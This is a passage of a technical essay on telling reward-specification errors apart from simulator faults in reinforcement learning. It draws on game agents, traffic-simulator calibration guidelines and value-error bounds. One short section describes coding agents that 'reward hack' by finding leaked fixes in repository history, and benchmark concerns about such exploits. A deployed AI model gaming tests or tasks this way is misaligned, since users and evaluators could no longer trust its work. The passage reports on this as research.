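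Dharna and colleagues class this as an environment fault because the researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over. They write that they would have classed it as a flawed reward if the researchers had instead penalized the agents for each takeover. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), which introduced the benchmark, describes a related precaution. In the ordinary game, an idle unit automatically fights back when attacked. The designers switched this off for the learning side but not for the enemy.

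Asking whether the designers would be pleased to see the same score in reality does not settle the matter here. Someone who only wanted victories would have been pleased, but these designers wanted their own agents to win the battles, and neither the reward nor the environment included that condition.

The other case is an early version of OpenAI's hide-and-seek, in which the ground went on forever. Hiders used their head start to grab a movable wall and run backward with it, blocking the seekers' view. Dharna and colleagues say the hiders always won this way, while Packt Hub mentions only rare cases of hiders running off with a box. The researchers put walls around the play area and added a penalty, which Baker and colleagues give as 10 points for leaving an 18-metre square. Dharna and colleagues class the case as an environment fault because the repair changed both the environment and the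 reward, but they admit that it "could easily have gone" in the other class.

Whether the penalty stops hiders from running away depends on its total size. A game has 240 steps, and the last 144 count for the score. Hiders who lost 10 points only once could still gain by running away, because staying hidden for those 144 steps earns 144 points. Losing 10 points at every step outside would be worse than being seen, which loses them 1 point a step. A solid wall needs no such calculation, although the hiders did later push a ramp through one.

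### Can a penalty replace a repair?

These cases suggest a general claim: whatever an engineer can forbid in the simulator, she can also penalize in the reward. Take the delivery robot that passes through fences. The engineer can make the fences solid, or she can leave them as they are and subtract $C$ points for each crossing. If every step earns between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, crossing is never worthwhile when

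$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}$$

The right side is the difference between the best and worst possible returns, so no later reward can make up for the penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ must exceed 100. The best policy then goes around the fences, much as it would if they were solid. This assumes that the robot can always avoid crossing. If crossings happen partly by chance, a policy may still accept a small risk of crossing.

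Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, prove a related result for unsafe states, such as a robot that has fallen over. In their version, a policy that reaches an unsafe state stays there and loses $C$ points at every step from then on. If a mistake leads to an unsafe state within $H$ steps, an optimal policy never makes that mistake when

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

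With the same rewards and discount factor, $C$ must exceed about 0.11 for $H = 10$ and about 1.73 for $H = 100$. These numbers are small because the policy also loses all the rewards it could have earned later. But keeping the policy in the unsafe state changes the transition function, so this method alters the environment as well as the reward.

Because very large penalties can hold back learning, *ROSARL* (2023) derives the smallest one that minimizes the chance of reaching unsafe states.

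Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, correct the reward for every transition at once, without a list of artifacts. To the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, they add

$$\Delta r = \log p_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s,a) - \log p_{\text{sim}}(s' \mid s,a)$$

A transition that is equally likely in the simulator and in reality needs no correction. One with a probability of 90 percent in the simulator and 1 percent in reality has its reward reduced by about 4.5 points. The method estimates these corrections with two classifiers that learn to tell simulated transitions from real ones. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that training on the corrected reward gives a nearly optimal policy for the real system if the best real policy does about equally well in the simulator. So under some conditions, changing the reward can compensate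 for wrong dynamics.

### Where the equivalence fails

Someone has to know about an artifact to write a penalty for it. Thomas and colleagues assume that the engineer can specify the unsafe states, which is reasonable for a fallen robot. It is less reasonable for Feldt's aircraft brakes, where the score already penalized excessive force but the overflow hid it. In the fence problem, the engineer's program must detect a crossing to penalize it, and if it can, she can probably make the fence solid.

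Eysenbach and colleagues avoid this problem by periodically running the partly trained policy on the real system to collect data. If the policy had learned to cut in five metres ahead of a faster car, this would mean trying the maneuver on a real road.

Their method also requires the simulator to allow every transition that is possible in reality. The method can discourage a policy from relying on simulated drivers who brake impossibly hard. But if the simulated drivers never slow down for the learner, as in Kurzer and colleagues' intersections, the policy cannot learn what happens when a driver does slow down, however the reward is changed.

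Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*, tested a case like this. They disabled one of a robot's action inputs in the training simulator but not in the target system, which was also simulated. Policies trained with the corrected reward did worse in the target than in training. The correction had made the robot's movements in the training simulator resemble ideal movements in the target, but the same commands moved the robot differently once the disabled input worked. Guo and colleagues got better results by training another policy to reproduce the movements instead of the commands.

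Even a penalty that works perfectly does not change the simulator's predictions. A driving policy that loses enough points for making others brake will stop cutting in, but if it does cut in once, SUMO will still predict that the car behind stops in time. An engineer who uses SUMO to estimate the policy's crash rate will therefore underestimate it.

### Why the distinction still matters

People who distinguish the two faults can accept that fixing either the simulator or the reward may stop a behavior in training. They care about which fix will still work after training.

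Suppose the engineers had dealt with the car that parks on the ramp by changing the simulator so that cars cannot stop on ramps. The simulated car would merge, and rewarding average speed would no longer favor parking. But the policy might still command the car to brake, because the simulator would override the command and the reward would not penalize it. On a real ramp, that command would stop the car. The change to the simulator would have hidden the fault in the reward without fixing it.

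Another StarCraft case shows why the choice of repair matters. Agents earned points for damaging enemy shields, and some enemies' shields grow back, so the agents let them recover and damaged them again. The researchers could have stopped this by turning off regeneration, but regeneration is a rule of the game, and agents trained without it would have been learning a different game. The built-in AI's takeover, by contrast, was a side effect of the training software, so it could be removed without changing the game.

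The distinction also helps engineers find the fault. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* separates misspecified scores from "unintended debugging", in which evolution exposes an unknown bug. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the two faults separately in its troubleshooting table. It suggests looking for a loophole in the reward when engineers suspect reward hacking, and checking whether a scripted policy can reproduce the impossible behavior when they suspect a simulator bug. Engineers can also change the reward and the simulator separately and compare the results.

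The one-fault view is right that a designer can make a mistake in either the simulator or the reward, and that the two have to fit together. It is much less useful for choosing a repair, because it gives no reason to prefer one that will still work outside the simulator.

### Language models and the term "reward hacking"

A separate dispute is over what to call cheating by language models. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) studies coding agents that look for the answer in a badly prepared software repository whose history still contains the later fix. It calls this reward hacking, although the leak is in the environment and the hidden tests that determine the reward may be sound. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also uses the term broadly, and includes a separate class for environment-level exploits such as rewriting tests.

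NIST, the US standards agency, uses "reward hacking" for unintended solutions that earn a high reward in training, and refers to "task loopholes" in evaluations. Some researchers object to using "reward hacking" for a finished model that cheats on a user's task, because the model receives no reward at that point and may have learned to cheat in some other way. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining exploits of learned rewards, visible tests and the execution environment into a single rate, and asks researchers to report whether the behavior continues after they close the loophole.

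## The view of transportation engineers: a traffic model is valid only for a stated use

In 2004, thirteen years before Flow connected a traffic simulator to reinforcement learning software, the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) published guidelines on using such simulators. Engineers who follow the guidelines ask whether a model of one road is accurate enough for one decision, such as whether to put traffic signals on a freeway ramp, rather than whether the simulator is accurate in general.

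FHWA's *Traffic Analysis Toolbox Volume III* (2004) defines a "model" as the software together with the inputs and parameters that an analyst has chosen for a specific application. By this definition, SUMO is only part of a model. An engineer can ask whether SUMO, with certain streets, traffic volumes and driver settings, reproduces a certain rush hour, but it makes little sense to ask whether SUMO itself is valid.

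*Traffic Analysis Toolbox Volume III* (Wunderlich, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2019) explains that even the most detailed simulator contains only some of the variables that affect real traffic, so no single model can be equally accurate in all conditions. This revision of the guidelines appears to be the latest, since the web page for the old edition (FHWA, 2004) directs readers to it.

### The seven steps

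Both editions divide a study into seven steps:

1. Planning: state the decision, the measures that will inform it, and the area and hours to model.
2. Data collection: gather road layouts, signal timings, traffic counts and travel times.
3. Base model: enter the roads, signals, traffic and driver settings into the software.
4. Error checking: find bugs and wrong inputs.
5. Calibration: adjust parameters until the output matches field data.
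6. Alternatives analysis: run the model with each proposed change and compare the results.
7. Final report: document the work so that another analyst can repeat it.

Wunderlich and colleagues illustrate these steps with the fictional Alligator City, where commuters cross a swamp by bridge or tunnel. Officials must choose between two packages of improvements. One adds adaptive signals, faster incident response and better traveler information. The other adds variable speed limits, a toll lane and wider lanes near the bridge. The planners state their objective in fewer than 75 words and estimate 800 to 1,200 hours of staff time over 15 months. They may use a performance measure only if engineers can observe it on the road, produce it in the simulator, and use it to distinguish between the two packages.

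Engineers can measure some of the driver settings in step 3 at the roadside, such as how closely cars follow one another, which gaps drivers accept, and how long the first car takes to move off at a green light. Wunderlich and colleagues list other settings as unobservable, including maximum braking and acceleration rates and drivers' courtesy toward cars that change lanes. Analysts usually start with the software's default values for these. The unobservable settings include those that determine whether a car causes a collision when it cuts in five metres ahead of another.

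Analysts also put deliberate inaccuracies into a model. If parked delivery vans block a lane nearly all day, Wunderlich and colleagues suggest deleting the lane. If cars waiting to leave a freeway line up on the shoulder, the analyst can lengthen the exit ramp. In some software, drivers start to change lanes when they reach a warning sign, so the analyst may have to move the sign to where real drivers start to do so. These changes make the simulated delays more realistic but the simulated road less accurate. That is reasonable in a study of delay, but a policy trained on the same model would learn to drive on a ramp that is longer than the real one.

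### Enough road and enough time

If a queue extends past the edge of the modeled road, or lasts beyond the end of the simulated period, the simulator misses some of the delay. The guidelines therefore call for a model that contains all the congestion in the area the project affects, as far as the budget allows. For a freeway project, FHWA recommended up to 2.4 kilometres of extra road at each end and up to 1.6 kilometres on either side. For a city street, it recommended at least one more intersection in each direction. An analyst studying a rush hour from 6 to 9 a.m. might simulate 5 to 10 a.m. so that the queues have time to form and clear.

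Suppose 2,000 cars an hour arrive at a bottleneck that can pass only 1,800. After an hour, 200 cars are waiting. Arrivals then fall to 1,200 an hour, and the queue clears in 20 minutes. The total delay is the area under a graph of the queue's length:

$$\tfrac12 \times 200 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 200 \times \tfrac13 \approx 133 \text{ vehicle-hours}$$

Now suppose the modeled road has room for only 50 waiting cars, and the simulation stops after the first hour. The road fills up in 15 minutes. Later arrivals wait outside the network, where the simulator does not count their delay, so it reports

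$$\tfrac12 \times 50 \times \tfrac14 + 50 \times \tfrac34 \approx 44 \text{ vehicle-hours}$$

The short model also misjudges improvements. The next table shows what happens if engineers raise the bottleneck's capacity to 1,900 cars an hour.

| Capacity | Actual delay (vehicle-hours) | Delay in the short model (vehicle-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 cars an hour | 133 | 44 |
| 1,900 cars an hour | 57 | 38 |
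| Reduction | 57% | 14% |

An official who relied on the short model would probably reject a project that removes more than half of the delay. Average travel times also leave out cars that never enter the simulation, which may have helped the policy that parked a car on the ramp.

Some programs also remove vehicles that have already entered. *Calibration*, a chapter of the Texas Department of Transportation's manual, describes a setting in Vissim, a commercial microsimulator, called the diffusion time, which limits how long a car can wait to change lanes before the program deletes it. Like SUMO's teleporting, this removes the most delayed drivers from the results. An average delay is hard to interpret unless the analyst also reports how many vehicles the program deleted and how many were still waiting to enter.

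Field counts can mislead in a similar way. A detector just past a bottleneck counts only the cars that got through, and far more drivers may have wanted to. If the analyst enters that count as the demand, the simulated queue may never form. Wunderlich and colleagues therefore advise counting from before congestion begins until it has cleared. When a model cannot cover the whole queue, they suggest simulating a longer period and estimating the missing delay separately.

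### Error checking before calibration

Calibration can hide mistakes. FHWA's *Error Checking* (2004) explains that without a separate checking step, analysts would end up with parameters "distorted to compensate for overlooked coding errors".

An analyst might model a three-lane freeway that carries 6,000 cars an hour, or one car per lane every 1.8 seconds, but enter only two lanes by mistake. The simulated road then carries too little traffic, so during calibration she shortens the time between cars to 1.2 seconds, which makes the count right. The model matches the field data, but its drivers follow one another much more closely than real drivers do. If she uses it to predict the effect of adding a lane, it gives a capacity of 9,000 cars an hour, while the real road would carry about 8,000. If the time between cars is a global setting, she has also raised the capacity of every other road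 in the model by half.

Errors of this kind are misleading, and FHWA's *Traffic Analysis Toolbox Volume XIV*, a guide to models in which drivers choose their routes, also lists undetected network errors among the biggest sources of rework and difficulty in calibration.

The analyst starts error checking with the software, installing the latest version and looking for known bugs on the developer's and user groups' websites. She then compares the inputs with maps, signal plans and traffic counts. Coloring each road by its speed makes a single 40 km/h segment stand out in a row of 56 km/h segments. Another common error is a pair of junction points in the same place. They look like one point on a flat map, but some of the roads connect to only one of them.

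Next the analyst watches the simulated traffic, starting with too few cars to get in one another's way. She follows single cars along several routes through the network. If a car brakes on an empty road, the cause is usually a coding error at that spot.

She then raises the traffic to 50 percent of the real volume, which is usually still too low to cause congestion. If a jam forms anyway, the cause may be a subtler error that affects how cars spread across the lanes or how far apart they drive. She also checks the flows at the entrances and exits to make sure all the traffic gets into and through the network.

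If simulated traffic still looks wrong at a bottleneck, FHWA advised the analyst to visit the site before changing anything, because real drivers often behave differently from what analysts expect. If the simulated drivers really are behaving oddly, the most common cause is a subtle mistake in the inputs. The analyst should suspect the software only after ruling that out.

The engineer can test the software on a problem small enough to solve by hand, such as a single road or intersection. For example, a signal might give one lane 30 seconds of green in every 90. If the first driver takes 2 seconds to react and cars then leave every 2 seconds, 14 cars get through per cycle, or 560 an hour. A simulator that lets 700 cars an hour through under the same assumptions has a fault. An equally simple test would have exposed the free energy in Karl Sims's swimming creatures, since it is easy to calculate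 how high a frictionless spring should bounce.

In Alligator City, these checks found three errors that affected ordinary simulated drivers: a stretch of parkway that was missing because someone had mistyped its number, a signal phase for an impossible left turn into a one-way street, and a badly placed warning sign. The checks would be less likely to reveal something that ordinary drivers never do, such as relying on the car behind to brake impossibly hard.

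In the 2004 text, FHWA suggested "tricking" or "forcing" the model when the software could not reproduce what happened on the road. Wunderlich and colleagues dropped that advice and instead recommend using different software or a custom extension. They also tell analysts to document any change that overrides the program.

### Comparing counts

Under the 2004 guidelines, the analyst calibrates the model's capacities first, then drivers' route choices, and then overall results such as travel times and queues.

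To judge whether traffic volumes match, engineers often use the GEH statistic, which TxDOT attributes to Geoffrey E. Havers. If $M$ is the volume in the model and $C$ is the volume counted on the road, both per hour, then

$$\text{GEH} = \sqrt{\frac{2(M-C)^2}{M+C}}$$

With $M = 1{,}100$ and $C = 1{,}000$, the GEH is $\sqrt{20{,}000/2{,}100}$, or about 3.1. TxDOT requires a GEH below 3 on every state road segment, on every ramp, and wherever traffic enters or leaves the area. On local streets, at least 85 percent of segments must be below 5. The total modeled flow must also be within 5 percent of the field total. A GEH of 3.1 would fail on a state highway but pass on a local street.

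The statistic allows larger percentage errors on quiet roads than on busy ones. An error of 10 percent gives a GEH of about 1 at 100 cars an hour and almost 10 at 10,000 cars an hour. This is reasonable because ten extra cars an hour on a side street seldom matter.

But the GEH also depends on whether the analyst enters volumes per lane or for the whole road, and whether those volumes are hourly. TxDOT uses volumes per lane. Suppose a three-lane road has 1,100 cars an hour in each simulated lane and 1,000 in each real one. The GEH is 3.1 per lane but 5.3 for the whole road. If the analyst enters 15-minute volumes for one lane without converting them to hourly rates, the GEH is 1.5. To interpret a report of "GEH below 5", a reader needs to know which volumes the analyst used.

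Free-flowing traffic and a jam can also produce the same count. A road carries 1,000 cars an hour with 10 cars per kilometre moving at 100 km/h, or with 50 cars per kilometre moving at 20 km/h. If the model has the faster traffic and the real road has the slower, the GEH is zero even though the real trip takes five times as long. Engineers therefore also check travel times. Under the older method, the simulated time has to be within 15 percent or one minute of the real one, whichever is larger.

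### What the experts complained about

Before revising the guidelines, FHWA asked more than two dozen experts from around the world what was wrong with current practice. They said that analysts relied too much on fixed or average traffic levels, and that the models often poorly represented how congestion builds up and clears.

They also complained that many of the simulations used to justify investments did not adequately represent crashes, bad weather and changes in demand. This can bias investment decisions. For example, a program that clears crashes quickly has no benefit in a model without crashes, so adding a lane looks better by comparison.

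Wunderlich and colleagues trace these habits to a time when analysts often had only vehicle counts from some of the larger roads. These analysts borrowed their idea of calibration from travel demand forecasting and tried to match average counts. More detailed data later became available, but according to the panel, analysts often ignored it or used it badly.

The experts' other main objection was to subjective standards. The 2004 edition contained phrases such as "to the analyst's satisfaction", which led to disputes because one party to a project could be satisfied when another was not. Because FHWA had set no clear criteria, readers mistook the examples in the guidelines for official rules.

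These are a panel's opinions, not a survey of traffic studies, so they don't show how many models were bad. Wunderlich and colleagues found them persuasive enough to make eliminating all subjective criteria a goal of the update, but did not entirely succeed. Their chapter on error checking still includes the phrase "to the analyst's satisfaction", and an analyst may move on to calibration when the animations "look fine based on judgment or field inspection".

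### Real days in place of an average day

Averaging traffic data across days can describe a day that never happened. If a crash blocks a lane on Monday and nothing goes wrong on Tuesday, the average shows a milder disruption than the crash caused, and the analyst has to invent a minor incident to reproduce it. The 2019 method avoids this by sorting real days into groups and calibrating a separate version of the model to one real day from each group.

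The analyst collects data on traffic demand, weather, incidents, travel times and bottleneck flows for many days, preferably a whole year. A clustering algorithm then groups similar days. In a case study of Interstate 405 near Seattle, Wunderlich and colleagues described 196 weekday mornings by ten attributes and sorted them into six groups. The largest group, with few incidents, contained 29 percent of the mornings. The others had low demand, poor visibility, many incidents, trouble at the bottlenecks, or bad weather together with incidents. An earlier study had calibrated the same model to an average day, but that day's travel times and flows matched well only with the group that had few incidents.

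Wunderlich and colleagues then used the model to compare two plans for repairing imaginary sinkholes in the freeway. Under the fixed plan, crews never work during rush hours. Under the flexible plan, they work through the morning rush on low-demand days, and the state pays for faster incident response and for measures that persuade some people not to drive.

| Method | Added delay, fixed plan | Added delay, flexible plan |
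|---|---|---|
| Average day | 2.57 million hours | 2.59 million hours |
| Six groups of days | 1.99 million hours | 1.83 million hours |

With the average day, the difference between the plans was too small to be statistically significant. With the six groups, the flexible plan caused 8 percent less delay, which was significant. The main reason is that faster incident response helps most on days with many incidents, and the average day included no incidents. But nobody repaired the freeway and measured the delay, and Wunderlich and colleagues assumed that the response teams would halve the length of incidents. The case study is good evidence that the choice of days can change a decision, but it does not establish that the new decision is right.

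### Variation envelopes and the four criteria

To pick a representative day, the analyst calculates the group's average travel time for each 15-minute interval. She then finds the day whose travel times differ least from those averages in percentage terms. In one group of 12 mornings in Alligator City, the ninth differed least, by 2.8 percent, and became the representative day. A full study would also include other routes and measures, such as the flow through each bottleneck.

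The next step is to decide how closely the model must match that day. Let $x(t)$ be the travel time on the representative day for people who leave in interval $t$, and let $\sigma(t)$ be the standard deviation of the travel times across all the days in the group. The variation envelope consists of two bands:

$$\text{wide band: } x(t) \pm 1.96\,\sigma(t) \qquad\qquad \text{narrow band: } x(t) \pm \sigma(t)$$

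At 8:00 in Alligator City, the trip took 29.1 minutes on the representative day, and the standard deviation was 1.14 minutes. The wide band therefore runs from 26.9 to 31.3 minutes and the narrow one from 28.0 to 30.2. The modeled trip time of 32.8 minutes is outside both.

The analyst also needs a limit for the average error. Let $z_i(t)$ be the travel time on another day $i$ in the group, $N$ the number of days and $T$ the number of intervals. The limit is the average difference between the representative day and the others:

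$$B = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left|x(t)-z_i(t)\right|$$

If $y(t)$ is the travel time in the model, it has to meet four criteria:

- Outliers: at least 95 percent of the values $y(t)$ are inside the wide band. With fewer than 20 intervals, one value may be outside.
- Inliers: at least two-thirds of the values are inside the narrow band, including those for the two worst intervals of the representative day. These two intervals may not be next to each other.
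- Absolute error: $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t |x(t)-y(t)| \le B$.
- Systematic error: $\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(x(t)-y(t)\big)\right| \le \frac{B}{3}$.

A trip that is a minute too long and another that is a minute too short both add to the absolute error. They cancel in the systematic error, so a large systematic error means that the model is wrong mostly in one direction.

Alligator City has 17 intervals between 6:00 and 10:00, and $B$ is 1.84 minutes.

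| Criterion | Requirement | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | At most 1 interval outside the wide band | 1 outside | Yes |
| Inliers | Two-thirds inside the narrow band, with both worst intervals | 14 of 17, with both | Yes |
| Absolute error | At most 1.84 minutes | 1.1 minutes | Yes |
| Systematic error | At most 0.61 minutes | 1.0 minute | No |

The simulated trips are too long in 15 of the 17 intervals, so the analyst has to adjust the model. Wunderlich and colleagues suggest the adjustment may mean slightly reducing the vehicles' target speeds. That must be a mistake, since lower speeds would normally make the trips even longer. After any change, the analyst has to check all four criteria again for every measure and location, because fixing one route can make another less accurate.

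TxDOT's *Calibration Criteria Calculations Example* works through another case, with 24 days and 12 intervals, and the model fails in the same way. Its average absolute error is only about half a minute, but it overestimates the travel time in 11 of the 12 intervals. An analyst who looked only at a graph of the two bands would have accepted both models.

These criteria are much less subjective than "to the analyst's satisfaction", but the analyst still has some control over how strict they are. The bands and the limit $B$ get wider when the days in a group differ more from one another, so careless grouping makes the test easier to pass. Wunderlich and colleagues acknowledge that clustering has no single right answer. For Interstate 405, their formula favored five groups, but they chose six because one of the five contained days that were too different from one another.

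The new method has not fully replaced the old one, partly because it needs much more data. TxDOT requires the new method for projects that need FHWA approval, but analysts can request an exception if the data are not available. For other projects in Texas, analysts may still use the 2004 guidelines and an average day.

### Testing the model on other data

A model that passes all four criteria is calibrated, but it is not validated in the usual sense. The analyst has adjusted the parameters until the model matched the representative day, so a good match on that day is partly a result of those adjustments. A simulator can have hundreds of adjustable parameters. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend adjusting as few as possible to save effort, but note that adjusting more makes a close fit easier. A close fit achieved by adjusting many parameters is also weaker evidence that the model will work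 on another day.

In the 2004 edition, FHWA defined validation as a comparison with field data that the analyst had not used in calibration. Wunderlich and colleagues left that sentence out of their edition's glossary. Both editions presume that the software's developer has already validated the program, and neither includes validation among the seven steps. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model is more than its software, because a developer who tested the program on a freeway in another state has not tested an analyst's driver settings for Alligator City.

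TxDOT's instructions for models in which drivers choose their routes do include the missing step, comparing the calibrated model with a second set of data. If the model reproduces those data too, the model and its parameters count as validated.

Such a test would take fairly little extra work under the 2019 method, since the analyst already has data for many other days. She could pick a second day from the same group, enter that day's traffic and incidents, and leave the driver settings unchanged. If the model met the four criteria again, she would have better grounds for trusting it. The current guidelines use the other days only to determine how much error to allow, and the analyst never simulates them.

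Even if the traffic model passed the test, the result would apply only to similar days with similar drivers, not to a learned driver that searches for the model's errors.

### From a calibrated model to a decision

Simulators use random numbers to decide such things as when cars arrive and how aggressive each driver is, so two runs of the same model give different results. Under the 2019 method, the analyst calibrates with a single run, on the grounds that these differences are small compared with those between groups of days. To compare alternatives she needs several runs. She starts with four and calculates the required number from

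$$n = \left(\frac{3.182\, s}{e\,\bar{y}}\right)^2$$

where $\bar{y}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the four results, $e$ is the error she can tolerate as a fraction of the mean, and 3.182 is the value from statistical tables for four runs and 95 percent confidence. In Alligator City, the mean was 32.7 minutes, the standard deviation was 1.46 minutes and the tolerance was 5 percent. This gives 8.07, so she needs nine runs. If the formula calls for more than 20, Wunderlich and colleagues advise looking for a coding error or an unrealistic gridlock before running anything more.

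More runs reduce only the random error. If the model has the wrong number of lanes, the average of a thousand runs will be precise but still wrong.

The final results do not determine which package Alligator City should choose. The planning time index in the table is the travel time on a very bad day (the 95th percentile) divided by the travel time on an empty road, so a lower value means a more reliable trip.

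| Package | Average trip (minutes) | Vehicles per hour | Planning time index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits, toll lane and wider lanes | 16.4 | 8,337 | 2.65 |
| Signals, incident response and information | 16.6 | 8,199 | 1.85 |

The second package makes the trip more reliable, while the first does slightly better on the other two measures. Wunderlich and colleagues leave the choice to the officials. A designer training a reinforcement learning policy for Alligator City would have to combine the three measures into one reward before training.

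Comparing two designs also requires less accuracy from a model than predicting the outcome of either one. If the model makes every trip a minute too long under both designs, the difference between them is still correct. The error cancels only if it is the same in both cases, which is more plausible when the simulated drivers behave the same way in both. A new signal plan may leave most driving habits unchanged, but replacing some of the drivers with a trained policy changes the behavior that the analyst calibrated, so the errors may be quite different with and without the policy.

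## Can an experiment tell a reward error from a simulator error?

An experiment can often separate the two errors if engineers can write down the true reward and measure what happens outside the simulator. They score the same trained policy four times, using the training reward and the true reward, each inside and outside the simulator. Sometimes, though, each error hides the other, and then there is no single answer for how much each contributed.

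### Four scores for one policy

Take a policy that has finished training and leave it unchanged. Its four scores are:

| | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| In the simulator | A | B |
| In reality | C | D |

The designers see A during training and care about D. The gap between them splits into two parts:

$$A - D = (A - B) + (B - D)$$

A − B is the reward term because only the reward changes between A and B, and B − D is the simulator term because only the world changes between B and D. If real trials are too dangerous or expensive, a better simulator can replace them, but the simulator term then measures only the difference between the two simulators.

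The subtraction makes sense only if both rewards use the same units. Subtracting a commute time in minutes from an average speed in metres per second is meaningless. Engineers can rescale both rewards, for example so that ordinary human driving scores 0 and the best known policy scores 100. But the sizes of the two terms then depend on which reference policies the engineers chose.

Here are three constructed cases. The last two columns show what happens if the engineer changes the reward first, as in the formula, or the world first, which gives (A − C) + (C − D).

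| A, B, C, D | Total gap | Reward changed first | World changed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 40, 90, 35 | 65 | 60 reward, 5 simulator | 55 reward, 10 simulator |
| 100, 98, 30, 28 | 72 | 2 reward, 70 simulator | 2 reward, 70 simulator |
| 100, 95, 95, 20 | 80 | 5 reward, 75 simulator | 75 reward, 5 simulator |

In the first row, most of the gap comes from the reward, as with the delivery robot that tips out its parcels. In the second row, nearly all of it comes from the simulator, as with the robot that drives through fences. The order hardly matters in either case.

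### When each error hides the other

In the third row, the outcome depends on the order. Suppose a learned driver earns reward for its own progress and loses reward for its own crashes, but its designers forgot to penalize crashes it causes among other cars. It trains in a simulator where other cars never crash into one another. It learns to cut in sharply, and the cars behind it always brake in time.

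An engineer who suspects the reward adds a penalty for crashes among other cars and rescores the driver in the simulator. No such crashes happen there, so the score drops only to 95. Even that small drop is perhaps because the true reward also counts the delay to other drivers. A colleague who suspects the simulator tests the driver on a real road with the original reward. Cars crash behind it, but the original reward has no penalty for that, so the score is again 95. The score is 20 only when the driver is tested on the real road and those crashes are counted.

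Of the 80 points, 5 come from the reward alone, 5 from the simulator alone, and 70 from the combination, so fixing only one error helps little. A driver retrained with the better reward in the old simulator would still never encounter a pile-up. If it were retrained in a realistic simulator with the old reward, it would encounter pile-ups but have no reason to avoid them. Averaging the two orders would assign 40 points to each error, but that split is a bookkeeping convention and hides the need to fix both.

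So an engineer needs all four scores. Two small differences from A are no proof that D is close to A.

### Rescoring and retraining

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) provides real numbers for one part of the table. The paper studies robots that navigate indoors to a given point. In its simulator, Habitat, a robot that hits a wall slides along it, while the real robot stops on contact. Policies learned to take shortcuts by sliding around obstacles.

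The researchers scanned a laboratory room, copied it into the simulator, and ran nine fixed policies through the same routes in both. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a policy reaches the goal by a shorter path. One policy, which used an ordinary color camera and had trained with sliding on, scored 0.80 in the original simulator, 0.64 with sliding turned off, and 0.61 in the real room. Turning off sliding therefore removed 0.16 of the 0.19 gap between the original simulator and the real room.

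Across all nine policies, the average score was 0.67 with sliding, 0.52 without it and 0.57 in reality, so the repaired simulator slightly underestimated real performance. One policy's score fell from 0.80 to 0.44 without sliding, well below its real score of 0.58.

Even this clear example is partly a scoring error. When a robot slid around an obstacle, the program measured its path as a straight line from the start of the step to the end, which could pass through the obstacle. The simulated physics gave the robot a shortcut, and the score also undercounted the distance it travelled. Turning off sliding removed both effects, so the 0.16 includes both simulator error and scoring error.

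Rescoring a fixed policy in this way shows how much of its score depended on the flaw. Retraining after the repair answers a different question, namely what the training algorithm finds in the changed setting. Kadian and colleagues' table allows a rough comparison. The three policies that had trained with sliding averaged 0.61 in the real room, and the six that had trained without it averaged 0.55. Training without the flaw did not by itself produce better robots. (The best of the nine, at 0.74, had trained without sliding, and those six policies had also trained with random errors in their movements, so the comparison isn't clean.)

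Each method can mislead if engineers use it alone. A policy may do badly in a repaired simulator only because it never trained there, not because it exploited a flaw in the old one. Retraining resolves that question if the new policy does well, as Lin and colleagues' merging policy did after training in randomized traffic. But retraining cannot show whether the reward or the simulator was at fault, because changing either one can often make the same behavior disappear. Results also vary by chance between training runs, so one retrained policy is weak evidence.

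### The simulation lemma

If the errors in the reward and the simulator are small, how far apart can the simulated and real values be? A standard result called the simulation lemma gives a limit. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1:

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

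Here $V$ is the policy's value in reality and $\hat V$ is its value in the simulator. The largest error in the reward for any one step is $\varepsilon_R$. Each state also has a total error, the sum of the absolute errors in its next-state probabilities, and $\varepsilon_T$ is the largest of these totals. If $\varepsilon_T$ is 0.02, the simulator misplaces at most 1 percent of the probability in any state, because misplaced probability counts twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra.

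With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. If the reward is exactly right and $\varepsilon_T = 0.02$, the lemma allows an error of

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.02}{2 \times 0.01^2} = 99$$

which is almost no guarantee at all. Lobel and Parr show that the usual proof is too pessimistic because it lets misplaced probability pile up beyond 100 percent. Their own bound is

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_T/2)}$$

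For the same numbers, the bound is about 49.7. It can't be improved, because some cases reach it. For example, a robot might earn one point per step for as long as it runs. In the simulator it runs forever, so its value is 100. In reality it has a 1 percent chance of breaking down for good at each step, so its value is 50.3. An engineer who watched a few dozen steps could easily miss the difference.

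A reward error of 0.01 per step, by contrast, changes the value by at most one point. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the reward error "not severe compared to the model error". That is right for a learned reward that is slightly inaccurate everywhere, but it doesn't apply to a badly chosen reward, which may be completely wrong about a parked car or a crash. If $\varepsilon_R = 1$, the bound is 100 however accurate the simulator is.

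The lemma's two terms have the same form as the split in the four-score table. Timor and colleagues prove a version of the lemma by comparing rewards at each step, first the true reward in the real and simulated states, then the true and learned rewards in the simulated state. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) divides the error in the same way. Both papers measure the reward error on simulated states, which corresponds to changing the reward first. In the pile-up example, that order would assign 75 of the 80 points to the simulator.

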